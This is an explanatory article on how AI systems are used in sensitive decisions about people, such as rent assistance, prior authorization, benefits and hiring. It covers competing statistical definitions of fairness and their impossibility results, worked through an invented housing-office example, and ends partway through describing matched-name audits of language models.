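# Measuring fairness in AI decisions about people, and routing sensitive cases to human review

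## How an AI system decides a case about a person

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence to help decide cases about people. Many of the newer systems contain a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. It can therefore process the letters, forms and scanned records in a case file. A *sensitive decision* is one that seriously affects a person's work, money, housing, health, liberty or public benefits. Measuring fairness in these decisions means finding out whether people in different groups, such as racial groups or men and women, fare differently without good reason. This requires examining more than the model, because several people and several pieces of software contribute to the decision an applicant receives.

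How common this is depends heavily on what one counts. Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed banks, insurers and investment firms in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that take several steps towards a goal. But no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes. American health insurers have gone further with prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises a survey by insurance regulators from 16 states. Of 76 companies selling individual major medical plans, 52 were using, planning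 or exploring AI to approve such requests, and only 9 to deny them. Those counts include systems still being planned or explored as well as those in use, and older statistical formulas as well as language models. State benefits offices are starting too. Florida's lawmakers included a system for checking food-assistance eligibility in the 2027 budget, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

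### From the documents to a score

Suppose a tenant applies to a city housing office for help with the rent. The office and its figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Pittsburgh's housing authority planned an AI pilot for its yearly re-checks of rent vouchers, which about a dozen specialists were handling with hundreds of cases each, according to Route Fifty's *Pittsburgh to launch AI pilot to expedite affordable housing applications* (2025).

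The tenant uploads a lease, some payslips, an identity document and a letter explaining the arrears. Even before anything is scored, groups can already differ in how easily they can supply these documents. A tenant with one salaried job can produce three matching payslips in minutes, but one who cleans houses for cash cannot, though she may well be poorer. The officials who wrote the form introduced that difference, and anyone who later studies only how the model handles complete files will miss it.

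The papers also contain signs of group membership, such as a name, an address or a reference from a church, even when the form leaves out race. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, describe software that their company, Anterior, runs for health insurers. The model gets no separate demographic fields, but it works from the same kind of clinical documents that they used to extract patients' sex, age and race for a fairness check.

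Next the file goes to the model. Few organisations build one from scratch. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of the industry respondents used workflows that rely on outside companies' general-purpose models. The housing office also starts from such a model and then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on examples of one task. An engineer takes, say, 20,000 old applications with the decisions that caseworkers made on them. A training program runs each application through the model, compares the output with the caseworker's decision, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to that decision.

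Training a model on caseworkers' past decisions usually makes it better at rent applications, but also fits it to whatever the caseworkers did, good or bad. If they used to doubt self-employed people from one district, the old files contain that pattern, though experiments are needed to show how much of it survives training. The choice of examples also matters, because it determines whose cases the model learns from. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on past unemployment claims in Colorado. They used only claims from January 2022 onwards, a sensible way to avoid the unusual ones from the height of the pandemic.

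The office has set up its model as an *agent*, which takes several steps or actions towards a goal rather than answering one question. It lists missing papers, looks up earnings in a wage database, writes to the landlord to confirm the rent and drafts a summary of the case. A database search may fail more often for people whose names have several spellings. The agent may also ask some applicants for more proof than others, which gives them more deadlines they could miss.

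Colorado's experimental tool had less autonomy. One component suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, chose from these topics, and a second component drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit or drop. Most British financial firms seem similarly cautious. In DIGIT's account of the survey, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

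Finally, the system gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to qualify. The office has set a threshold of 70, so the system recommends approval for scores of 70 or more and refusal for anything lower. A score of 65 may not mean the same thing for every applicant. If the old files included few people with irregular incomes, the model may give such people middling scores whether they qualify or not, and the system will then recommend refusing most of those who do. The managers who chose 70 over 60 were probably thinking about the budget, but their choice also determined how many of these people the system would recommend refusing.

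### From the score to the outcome

A *routing rule* decides which cases go to a human reviewer. In the invented office, recommended approvals go straight to payment and recommended refusals go to a caseworker. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a similar arrangement in WISeR, a pilot in which technology companies have reviewed requests for certain treatments in six states since January 2026. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible and requires a human clinician to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Anterior's software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person, so it never recommends a refusal.

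Such a rule protects people from being refused by software alone, but it can make one group wait longer if more of its members are sent for review, and waiting is itself a harm. Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that hospitals in Washington, one of the WISeR states, reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they once completed in about two weeks. The hospital association surveyed only 16 hospitals, and its figures do not separate patients by group. A different part of the WISeR design could matter more for group differences. CMS planned to exempt doctors and suppliers with a strong approval record from review, so a patient's chance of avoiding the wait would depend on which doctor they have.

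The caseworker can accept the recommendation or *override* it by deciding differently. Human decisions can also be wrong or inconsistent. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food-assistance denials in the United States are incorrect, and they describe a "benefits roulette" in which the result may depend more on the official than on the facts. They also ran a randomised trial of their Colorado tool on historical claims. The tool did not improve quality or speed compared with adjudicators working without it in the same test environment, though it may have reduced the variation between adjudicators. Consistency could matter more to applicants than speed, provided officials do not start making the same mistakes.

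Agencies often stress that a staff member makes the decision. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Michigan officials, AI tools flag discrepancies while staff remain responsible for every food-assistance decision. The state has reason to insist on this because a fraud-detection model it deployed in 2013 led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people claiming unemployment benefits.

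But the person formally responsible for a decision may have little left to judge by the time the file arrives. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters, who mostly felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. Several used AI to write the job criteria, interview questions and scoring sheets, and then to summarise the candidates. One recruiter said "I can almost blindly move those 15%" about applicants whom an AI agent had passed, and still felt in control. Another said that colleagues very rarely go back to the interview transcript behind a summary. The interviews show how AI output can shape a decision well before anyone calls it a recommendation, but not how common this reliance is, because all 22 recruiters used these tools and had volunteered to talk. In the housing office, the caseworker who opens the tenant's file sees the agent's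 summary first and may look at nothing else.

If the caseworker refuses, the tenant can appeal. The case's *outcome* is what the person finally receives after the model, any reviewer and any appeal. Appeals can correct many errors for the people who make them. Carroll (2025) presented figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, on Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of prior-authorization denials and won 81.7% of those appeals. People with strong cases presumably appeal more often, so we cannot conclude that four in five of all denials were wrong, but many wrong denials probably stood because nobody challenged them. If a group's members have less time, weaker English or no one to help with the paperwork, fewer of the errors in their cases will be corrected, even if the appeal judges are impartial.

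### Different treatment and different results

Suppose two tenants file applications that are identical except for the names, one suggesting group A and the other group B. If the system gives the first a score of 74 and the second 68, it has treated like cases differently. A difference in results is separate, and occurs when a larger share of group A than of group B gets the money. American lawyers make roughly this distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

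Either can occur without the other. An office might require a formal lease from everyone and therefore refuse far more people from a group in which subletting is common. A model might score B names lower in one district and higher in another, so that the citywide totals look even.

A gap in results between groups does not by itself prove unfairness. Selvaraj and colleagues reject equal approval rates as a test for prior authorization, because medical guidelines legitimately differ by sex and age. Instead, they compare how often the model's recommendation differs from a nurse's decision in each group. They treat a gap between groups as negligible when the whole range of values compatible with the data lies within five percentage points of zero. This test is reasonable for treatments that only some people need, but it assumes the guideline itself is sound, so a guideline that served one group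 badly would pass.

### The rent-assistance example in numbers

The housing office now receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these applicants, 600 in A and 300 in B truly qualify. A group's *base rate* is the share of its applicants who qualify, here 60% for A and 30% for B. The difference could have an innocent cause, such as an outreach campaign that drew many applicants from B with incomes above the limit. The model recommends approving 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

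| Group A | Model recommends approval | Model recommends refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 480 (right) | 120 (wrong) | 600 |
| Not qualified | 80 (wrong) | 320 (right) | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Model recommends approval | Model recommends refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 240 (right) | 60 (wrong) | 300 |
| Not qualified | 140 (wrong) | 560 (right) | 700 |
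| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Four basic rates come straight out of these counts. Here they describe the model's recommendations, but the same formulas work for final outcomes.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approvals as a share of all applicants | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 380 / 1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate | approvals as a share of qualified applicants | 480 / 600 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
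| False positive rate | approvals as a share of unqualified applicants | 80 / 400 = 20% | 140 / 700 = 20% |
| Precision | qualified people as a share of approvals | 480 / 560 = 86% | 240 / 380 = 63% |

"Positive" here means the favourable decision. In fraud detection, a positive is usually an accusation, so it helps to check which meaning an author uses.

The selection rates differ because fewer people in B qualify. Dividing B's rate by A's, the higher of the two, gives an *impact ratio* of 0.68. Precision is lower for B because the model approves 20% of unqualified applicants in each group, and B has 700 of them to A's 400, so B gets more wrong approvals and fewer correct ones. The model makes 200 wrong recommendations per 1,000 applicants in each group, so an error-rate comparison like Anterior's would show no gap. Whether any of these differences is unfair depends on the definition of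 fairness, and the definitions conflict.

The tables also assume certainty about who qualifies, which no real office has. In their study of 7,166 real cases, Selvaraj and colleagues used the decisions of trained nurses as the standard. If the nurses had been harder on one group, a model that copied them exactly would have been counted as making no errors.

The figures so far cover only the model's recommendations. Under the office's routing rule, caseworkers then review 440 refusals from A and 620 from B. Suppose they reverse half of the wrong refusals in A (60 people) but only a quarter of those in B (15 people), and change nothing else. Now 540 of the 600 qualified applicants in A get help (90%), compared with 255 of 300 in B (85%), even though the model's true positive rate was the same for both groups. Nobody has reviewed the 80 wrong approvals in A or the 140 in B, because the routing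 rule doesn't send approvals to caseworkers. The office can trace the new gap to its caseworkers only if it has stored the model's recommendation and the final decision separately for every case.

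## Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

In the housing office's tables, the model is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, yet it recommends approval less often in group B, and more of its approvals there are mistakes. One critic could call this fair and another unfair, and each could cite a published definition. A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found both claims roughly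 true. Once the ratings were equally reliable, some such imbalance was unavoidable, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

### Six definitions

In the table below, Y = 1 means an applicant truly qualifies, D = 1 means the system approves them, and S is their score. P stands for a share, so group A's true positive rate (TPR), P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A), is the share of its qualified applicants whom the system approves. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for unqualified applicants (Y = 0).

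| Definition | Formula | The complaint behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(D = 1 given A) = P(D = 1 given B) | "People in my group get help less often." |
| Equal error rates | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 given Y = 1, B), and the same for Y = 0 | "The office turns away more of the qualified people in my group." |
| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 given D = 1, B) | "Approval is a less reliable sign of need in your group than in mine." |
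| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, B), for every score s | "The same score means something different for us." |
| Individual fairness | difference between S(x) and S(x′) ≤ d(x, x′), where d measures how unlike two applications x and x′ are | "Someone just like me got a much better score." |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(D = 1 given X) = P(D = 1 had the group been different, given X), where X is everything on file | "I would have got the money if I belonged to the other group." |

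Many authors call equal selection rates *demographic parity* or *statistical parity*. This is the only group comparison in the table that ignores who qualifies, and most objections to it stem from this. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even a flawless predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ. In the housing office, a flawless model would approve 60% of A and 30% of B. Chouldechova considers the definition well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

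Calibration is similar to precision, but it compares the groups at each score separately instead of pooling everyone above the threshold. The argument for calibration is that people should be able to use the score without thinking about groups. If a score of 65 went with a 65% chance of qualifying in A but only 50% in B, a caseworker who knew this would have a reason to treat two tenants with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* and use a stricter version of calibration, in which a score of 65 must also mean a 65% chance.

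Calibration alone is weak protection, though. Suppose the office gave every tenant in A a score of 60 and every tenant in B a 30. Those scores match the base rates, so they are calibrated, but a threshold of 50 would approve all of A and nobody in B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a more realistic case. A bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers could score people by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If people in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates regardless of race, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank still refuses creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

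Individual and counterfactual fairness concern single applicants. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012 as the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. The difficulty is in defining the distance d, which measures how similar two people are. For example, someone has to decide whether a cleaner with a notebook of cash payments is similar to a clerk with three payslips and the same income. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that the 2012 proposal gave no workable measure. They prefer to count people as similar when their estimated risk is similar, whatever their group.

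Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Changing only the name on a tenant's file doesn't test this, because in another group she might also have had different schooling, a different job and a different address, and the definition counts the influence of group membership through all of these. Looser versions let the designer allow group membership to affect the decision through some factors but not others. For instance, a college might accept the effect of race on how well prepared a student is, but not its effect on access to test coaching.

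In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that many causal definitions of fairness can harm the groups they should protect. One problem is that nobody knows exactly what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping them the same person. Researchers can partly avoid this by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that under fairly mild conditions, the causal definitions force the college in their example to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

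Hiding group membership from a model can make its decisions less fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found this when predicting diabetes from age and body mass index. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and build, so a model without race underestimates Asian Americans' risk. When such a model puts a patient's risk at a cut-off of 1.5%, the actual risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS has a similar problem with sex. Among Florida defendants with a score of seven, about 55% of the women and 65% of the men reoffended. The researchers accept that the legal and political benefits of leaving out race or sex may sometimes be worth the loss in accuracy.

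### Why the definitions cannot all hold

The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates takes only a few lines to derive. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The system approves N × p × TPR people rightly and N × (1 − p) × FPR people wrongly. The ratio of wrong to right approvals is therefore

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR).

Precision is the share of approvals that are right, so the same ratio also equals (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

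**FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.**

Chouldechova published this identity using the false negative rate (1 − TPR) instead of the true positive rate. It holds for any set of decisions, whether they come from a model, a caseworker or random chance. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

In the rent example, p / (1 − p) is 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B. With equal error rates, the model's precision was 86% in A and 63% in B. If the office wants to raise B's precision to 86% without refusing any more of B's qualified tenants, the identity gives a false positive rate of 20% for A and 5.7% for B. The model would have to cut its wrong approvals in B from 140 to 40, while its errors in A stayed the same.

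The office also can't raise B's precision to A's level by approving more of B's qualified tenants. Even if it approved all 300 of them and kept the false positive rate at 20%, precision would only reach 68%. It could instead lower A's precision to B's level, but that would mean approving 280 unqualified people in A rather than 80, which would help no one in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. If scores are calibrated in the strict sense they use, the average score in each group must equal its base rate, so 60 in A and 30 in B. If qualified people must also have the same average score, h, in both groups, and unqualified people the same average score, l, then 0.6h + 0.4l = 60 and 0.3h + 0.7l = 30. The only solution is h = 100 and l = 0, so every qualified person gets 100 and every unqualified person gets 0. Unless prediction is perfect, at least one of the conditions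 fails.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates even more sharply. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that is 30 points × 0.6, or 18 points (56% versus 38%). To close this gap while keeping error rates equal, the office would have to make TPR equal to FPR. A qualified tenant would then be no more likely to get help than an unqualified one, as in a lottery.

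Smola and Smola (2026) turn this into a general limit in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates is always at least the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR) in either group. If the housing office limited this sum to five points, its model could approve qualified tenants at most 17 points more often than unqualified ones. That would be a poor use of public money, since the model could, for example, approve 60% of the qualified tenants and 43% of the unqualified ones.

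A single yes-or-no decision can have equal selection rates and equal precision across two groups with different base rates. The true positive rates must then differ in inverse proportion to the base rates, according to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). B's base rate is half of A's, so qualified tenants in A would be half as likely to be approved as qualified tenants in B.

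The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, and neither is common. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the definitions together but don't guarantee it, because a model can still have very different error rates in two groups with the same base rate.

### How much an approximate version helps

Few offices need the rates to match exactly, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small gaps are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a score nearly satisfies their conditions, either the score is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This leaves open how close "nearly" is in practice.

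Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They let precision and both error rates differ by a few points between groups, then counted the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfied all three tolerances. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a ten-point tolerance. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations worked as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

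They then tried real data on exam results, loans, diabetes and the American census. For each task, an optimisation program searched for lists of people to select, keeping the gaps within bounds without lowering precision. For employment among men and women, with base rates of 49% and 44%, it found suitable lists of every size. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, it found none. It also found none for boys and girls in the Ukrainian exam, although their base rates were only six points apart. Both rates were close to zero, and the method works best when base rates are near 50%.

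These results show less than the title suggests, because the program had access to the true answers when it chose its lists, and an office does not. A suitable list can exist even if no model can find it from the application forms.

Tolerances in percentage points can also hide large relative differences. A much better housing model might still have a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but wrongly approve 7% of unqualified people in A and 2% in B. Precision would then be 94.5% in both groups and every gap would be within five points, even though the base rates differ by 30 points. But an unqualified person in A would be three and a half times as likely to be approved as one in B. That may not matter much when the decision is about rent money, but it would matter if the system were flagging people for fraud and the 7% and 2% were innocent people.

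Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify fairness in their sense. If the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will always show a gap, even when a model passes everything on the list. Their notion of unfairness is broad, since a criterion can be the average of almost any function of the applicants' data, and many of the resulting gaps would interest no one. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but it doesn't identify which gaps matter.

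### Error rates depend on who is near the threshold

Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, as well as on the base rate and the quality of the model. Even if a model applies the same standard to everyone, it will make more mistakes about a group in which most people are borderline than about one in which most people clearly qualify or clearly don't.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this conflict with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. Suppose doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, a cut-off chosen by weighing the nuisance of a blood test against the benefit of early treatment. They would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would test 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans.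 The policy therefore violates equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, although it applies the same medical standard to every patient.

Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. They would then miss some Asian patients at higher risk and test some white patients who would be better off without the test. Error rates average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, but whether there is a double standard depends on decisions about people close to it. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. The researchers prove that for almost every set of differing risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient will violate both equal selection rates and equal false positive rates.

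This is a serious objection to requiring equal error rates, but the diabetes example supports it unusually well because blood tests are not scarce and everyone wants roughly the same thing. Money for rent assistance, by contrast, runs out, so approving one tenant can mean refusing another.

The spread of estimated risk also depends on what the office knows. If tenants with irregular incomes get middling scores only because the office has little evidence about them, the sensible response to their higher error rate is to collect better evidence. The gap in error rates then reflects a real problem, but moving the threshold wouldn't solve it.

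### When the recorded truth is wrong

Every definition that uses Y assumes that someone has recorded Y correctly. Suppose the housing office takes Y from old case files, which list 300 qualified tenants in B. B actually had 400, but past caseworkers disbelieved 100 people who earned cash and recorded them as unqualified. The model has learnt this pattern and approves only 20 of those 100. When the office checks the model against its files, it finds a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The real rate for B is 65%, because the model approves 240 of the 300 listed tenants and 20 of the other 100, or 260 out of 400.

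Corbett-Davies and Goel call this *label bias* and give the example of arrests. Among people who commit the same minor offence, particularly drug use, police in the United States arrest Black and white people at different rates. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the chance that a Black defendant will offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy fix, because arrests and convictions are usually the only records available. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe those records are less distorted.

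The best-known case is a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The score predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same score Black patients were sicker. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration check against costs would have found little wrong. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, and the researchers found that predicting a measure of illness would have put more Black patients in the programme.

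Records can also be missing, because an office seldom learns whether the people it refused would have qualified. This gap is known as selective labels. The equal selection rates criterion has an advantage here, because the office can calculate B's impact ratio of 0.68 without knowing who truly qualified. The caseworkers' old mistakes don't change that number, but the office can't tell from it alone whether anything is wrong.

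### Do these statistics measure fairness at all?

Hedden thinks that most of them do not, and argues it with coins. Twenty people sit in room A and twenty in room B. Everyone has a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The statistics still come out like this:

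| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

The algorithm uses the only relevant information, does not use the room, and could not do better. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so the criteria it violates cannot be necessary for fairness. This rules out all but calibration among eleven statistical criteria in the literature. On this view, the impossibility theorems are much less alarming, since they mostly show that criteria fairness does not require cannot all be satisfied together.

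Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be evidence of unfairness, that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and that a fair prediction can still feed an unjust decision. When a fair prediction does lead to an unjust decision, Hedden would usually keep the algorithm and change something else, just as a city might keep a congestion charge and cut income tax for poorer drivers.

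Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper with three co-authors that replies to Hedden's example. The label on a coin describes that one coin, but a model scores a tenant from how similar people turned out. The co-authors think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. The reply is strongest where the comparison with others is poor. If a model had a lot of good evidence about each person, its scores would be more like the labels, and Hedden's example would be harder to dismiss.

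Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of race or sex. If actually qualifying for rent money is what justifies getting it, qualified tenants in groups A and B should have the same chance of getting it. This means the true positive rate should be equal for both groups.

I think the disagreement is about whether fairness requires equal chances for people who are in fact equally deserving, or only for people who look equally deserving on the available evidence.

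Hedden takes the second view and adds that attaching prizes to the coins would not make the algorithm unfair. A qualified tenant with messy paperwork has reason to prefer the first view.

Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), argues that both sides define the problem too narrowly. The theorems apply to a single decision point, with the base rates and consequences already fixed. Green's "substantive" approach involves asking why the groups have different base rates and why the decision has such large consequences. The housing office could address the causes of one group's higher arrears, or lower the stakes, for example by giving every applicant a month's rent while caseworkers check the papers. Neither step makes the fairness criteria compatible, but both reduce the harm the conflict can do. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*,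 share Green's underlying concern and write that justice has no natural formulation in a purely predictive framework. However, the official who must choose the threshold seldom controls the housing budget, let alone the labour market.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that fairness is a property of the whole system of officials, rules, software and appeals, not of algorithms. Narayanan calls this system an "algorithmic bureaucracy". When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Tests of the score alone would not have predicted this, since the main cause was that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere.

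Narayanan also objects that comparing groups draws attention away from other complaints. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial gap, it would still be reasonable to ask whether a state should jail people for crimes they have not committed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative and leaves open whether they concern fairness or justice. Narayanan's other example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that picked people at random would pass a test of equal selection rates and equal error rates, as the lottery did above.

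Narayanan still considers the statistics useful as diagnostics, which can alert people to discrimination somewhere in the system, but harmful as constraints that a designer must satisfy. That seems right, and it fits Hedden's concession that a violation can be evidence.

The conflict remains when we measure the whole system instead of the model alone, because the identity also applies to final outcomes. After the caseworkers' review in the rent example, 90% of qualified tenants in A and 85% in B get help. Precision is 87% in A and 65% in B, and selection rates are 62% in A and 40% in B. The office still has to decide which of these gaps calls for an explanation, and it will need to look at the files and the caseworkers to find one.

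## Tests that change only the applicant's name

The housing office can directly check one explanation, that its model scores the same file differently when the name on it changes. In a *matched-application test*, an engineer copies a tenant's application, replaces a name that suggests group A with one that suggests group B, runs both versions through the model and compares the scores. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the tenant truly qualified, because the right answer must be the same for both versions.

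The test measures only different treatment of files that are identical except for the applicant's name. A model that requires a formal lease from everyone would pass, regardless of how that requirement affected group B's approval rate. The test is also narrower than counterfactual fairness, which concerns more than the name.

### From newspaper adverts to language models

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers on each with ones in the other city.

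The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were far more common among white babies than African-American ones, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect someone with each name to be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among African Americans but which many respondents didn't associate with them. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random and counted the callbacks, meaning invitations to an interview.

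Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap. A better résumé helped applicants with African-American-sounding names less than it helped those with white-sounding names.

The same experiment costs much less with a language model, and an engineer can put every name on every file. Suppose the housing office takes 50 old applications and removes the names and other hints of the applicant's group, such as a reference from a church. It then picks ten names for each of two groups, because with only one name per group it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the group or from that particular name. Putting each name on each application gives 50 × 20 = 1,000 versions. The engineer can ask the model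 to rate each application, to approve or refuse it, or to rank several applications side by side.

For ratings, the usual analysis is a regression, which splits each score into parts:

**score = usual score of that file + b × (1 for a group B name, 0 for a group A name) + effect of the particular name + noise**

The main result is b, the average change in score when the name suggests group B. If every file appears equally often with both groups' names, b is the difference between the two average scores. The regression is still useful because it shows how uncertain that difference is, taking into account the repeated use of the same files and names. For example, an estimate of −0.8 points with a margin of error of 1.1 is compatible with anything from a 1.9-point penalty to a 0.3-point advantage for group B.

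A small average effect can still hide differences in how a model treats each group. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, pay, reputation, education and three kinds of first name. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 project descriptions. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the names had almost no effect on average. But the model weighted qualifications differently depending on the group the name suggested, much as the Boston and Chicago employers had.

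The office also needs to know the model's *noise floor*, which is how often its answer changes between repeated runs on the same file. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical agent acted differently in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% when the question concerned caution with controlled drugs. If swapping the names changes 10% of a model's decisions, most of those changes could be noise. Random changes should help and hurt both groups equally, so they mainly mislead auditors who count changed answers without checking which group gained.

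### Did the direction of bias reverse?

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this kind on a language model, reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They wrote questions about 70 kinds of decision and changed only the person's age, race and gender. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was more likely to suggest a favourable outcome for women and non-white people, and less likely to do so for older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal shrank the gaps.

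Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much bigger test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

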